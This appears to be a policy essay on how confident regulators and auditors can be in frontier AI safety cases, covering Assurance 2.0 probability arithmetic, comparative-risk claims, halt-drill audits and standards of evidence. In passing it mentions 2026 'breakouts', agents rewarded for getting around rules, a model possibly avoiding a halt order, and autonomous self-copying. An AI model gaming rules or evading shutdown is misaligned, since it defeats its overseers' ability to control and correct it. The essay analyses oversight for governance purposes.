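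*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This includes the claim that the system won't enable new kinds of attack. Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the safety case it examines relies instead on the claim that the developer would detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days.

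That is a reasonable move, because a response can be rehearsed and a prediction of the unknown can't. But then somebody has to show that the monitoring would notice an unfamiliar attack. In one illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three claims behind the seven-day promise probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 43\%.$$

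The result could be as low as 30% or as high as 60% if they are not independent. For 95% confidence in a fragment with seven components, each component needs

$$0.95^{1/7} \approx 99.3\%.$$

A full safety case has many more components, and 95% confidence is far too low if being wrong could mean a catastrophe. Under the worst-case reasoning used for flight software, a 5% doubt about the argument counts as a 5% chance of failure, however small the risk the argument is meant to establish. That is too pessimistic if a flawed argument would rarely lead to disaster, but the company would need evidence of how rarely.

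The confidence figures are hard to check. Barrett and colleagues use the comparison of a weather forecaster who is 95% sure of sunshine because 19 in 20 such forecasts have come true. A safety case for preventing catastrophes has no comparable track record. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise. This makes the figures easier to reproduce but, as with SaferAI's simulated experts, not necessarily more accurate.

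Under Assurance 2.0, if investigators can neither confirm nor dismiss a doubt, the claim it affects stays "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it. Applied literally, this rule would leave the main claim unsupported indefinitely because of the doubt about whether a test score predicts catastrophe. The company can instead accept the doubt as a residual risk, but it must first assess how large that risk is, which is what the indicator was supposed to measure.

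Companies can avoid estimating absolute risk by arguing that a new model is no riskier than an existing one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the existing systems used for comparison were never formally certified. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor could be 2.6 times as risky as the original.

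In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on showing, once a model is finished, that tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers rely on design decisions made throughout a plane's development as well as test results, and they keep revising the safety case until the plane retires. A case written only to support a release can become "paper safety", a formality for approving what the company already wanted to do.

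Evidence from throughout development would make an AI safety case stronger. It might have helped before the breakouts of 2026, since OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around rules. But it wouldn't validate the case's conclusion, just as good development practice doesn't validate a safety claim about flight software.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI uses safety cases. The company now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release, a form of staged operation. Some of its claims are easy to test. For example, OpenAI says it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and an auditor could check this by ordering 300 unannounced halts. If all succeeded, the failure rate under those conditions would probably be below 1%. The drills wouldn't show whether anyone would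 notice in time that a halt was needed, or whether a model could avoid one if it tried.

### What an auditor could verify

Regulators could set the required standard of evidence at several levels. From strongest to weakest:

| Standard | What the company must show | What an auditor could verify today |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome validation | High readings precede the harm more often than low ones | Forecasts of common misbehavior, but nothing about catastrophes |
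| Tested causal steps | Trials support each step from reading to harm | Results for steps that people can repeat, such as novices attempting laboratory tasks |
| Validated intermediate outcomes | Readings predict lesser harms with the same causes | Whether scores predate incidents, and whether the logs are complete |
| Calibrated experts | The experts' stated ranges contain the truth as often as they should | Their answers to questions with known answers |
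| Documented reasoning | A written method, fixed in advance | Whether the document exists and the company followed it |

The EU code and SB 53 both require companies to document their reasoning. This has some value, because an auditor can then catch a company that moves a threshold after seeing the score. Only the EU code also requires rigorous tests that could support some of the causal steps in that reasoning.

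Testing causal steps offers the most room for improvement now. If a company claims that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its safeguards succeed, an auditor could check this with about 300 independent attempts, all of which would have to fail. The auditor should also ask whether 1% is low enough, since an attacker with a 0.5% chance per attempt would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 independent attempts. There is no comparable test for other steps, such as how many people would try to use a model for an attack.

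The main obstacle to validating indicators against intermediate outcomes is that companies don't publish agent-hours and incident logs. Checking experts' calibration takes fewer resources and could begin this month, but it can't be done for one-in-a-million events.

The order is only a guide, because a strong standard applied badly can be worse than a weak one applied well. BP's injury rates at Texas City were real outcomes but the wrong ones, and a careful written analysis of the stack's earlier releases would have been more useful. One indicator may also need several standards, with trials for some steps and expert judgement for the rest.

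### Whether rules should demand validation

If regulators accepted only indicators validated against catastrophes, no indicator would qualify. Companies would then be unable to release any model if release required a validated indicator, or would lose the few warnings they have if they could ignore unvalidated ones. Cohere's framework shows how warnings could come to be ignored. It excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because studies of that risk are "limited in their methodological maturity". That is a fair description of the studies, but their weakness doesn't show that the risk is small.

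A demand for numbers could also produce false precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the assumptions behind them. Using a band instead of a single estimate can change a decision. In the earlier example, a $100 million pause would prevent an expected $500 billion in losses if a catastrophe were otherwise certain. At a single estimate of 1 in 5,000, the pause only breaks even. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, the average is about 1 in 990 and the expected saving is about $505 million, nearly all of it from the 1 in 500 case.

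Those who want validation can reply that the top of the band is also a guess. If it were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 500, the expected saving would fall to $55 million, less than the pause would cost. Whoever sets the band can therefore determine the decision, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to set it low. According to SaferAI's scoring, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also let the companies take competitors' weaker safeguards into account, so the companies could lower their standards without any new evidence about the danger.

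Unvalidated thresholds are hardest to justify when a company uses one to declare a model safe. Using the same threshold as an alarm requires less proof, because the losses from a needless pause are limited and fairly easy to estimate. A rule could let weak evidence trigger precautions but count a low score in favor of release only after the causal steps linking the score to harm have been tested. This would delay some safe models while they waited for trials, and regulators would have to decide how much expert judgement to accept for the steps that nobody can test.

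The EU code already contains part of such a rule. Companies must report the foreseeable conditions in which their justification for a release would no longer hold. A company could meet this requirement with a vague sentence about changing circumstances, or it could name a result that would prove its justification wrong, such as novices succeeding at a laboratory task twice as often as it assumed. An auditor could then run that trial.
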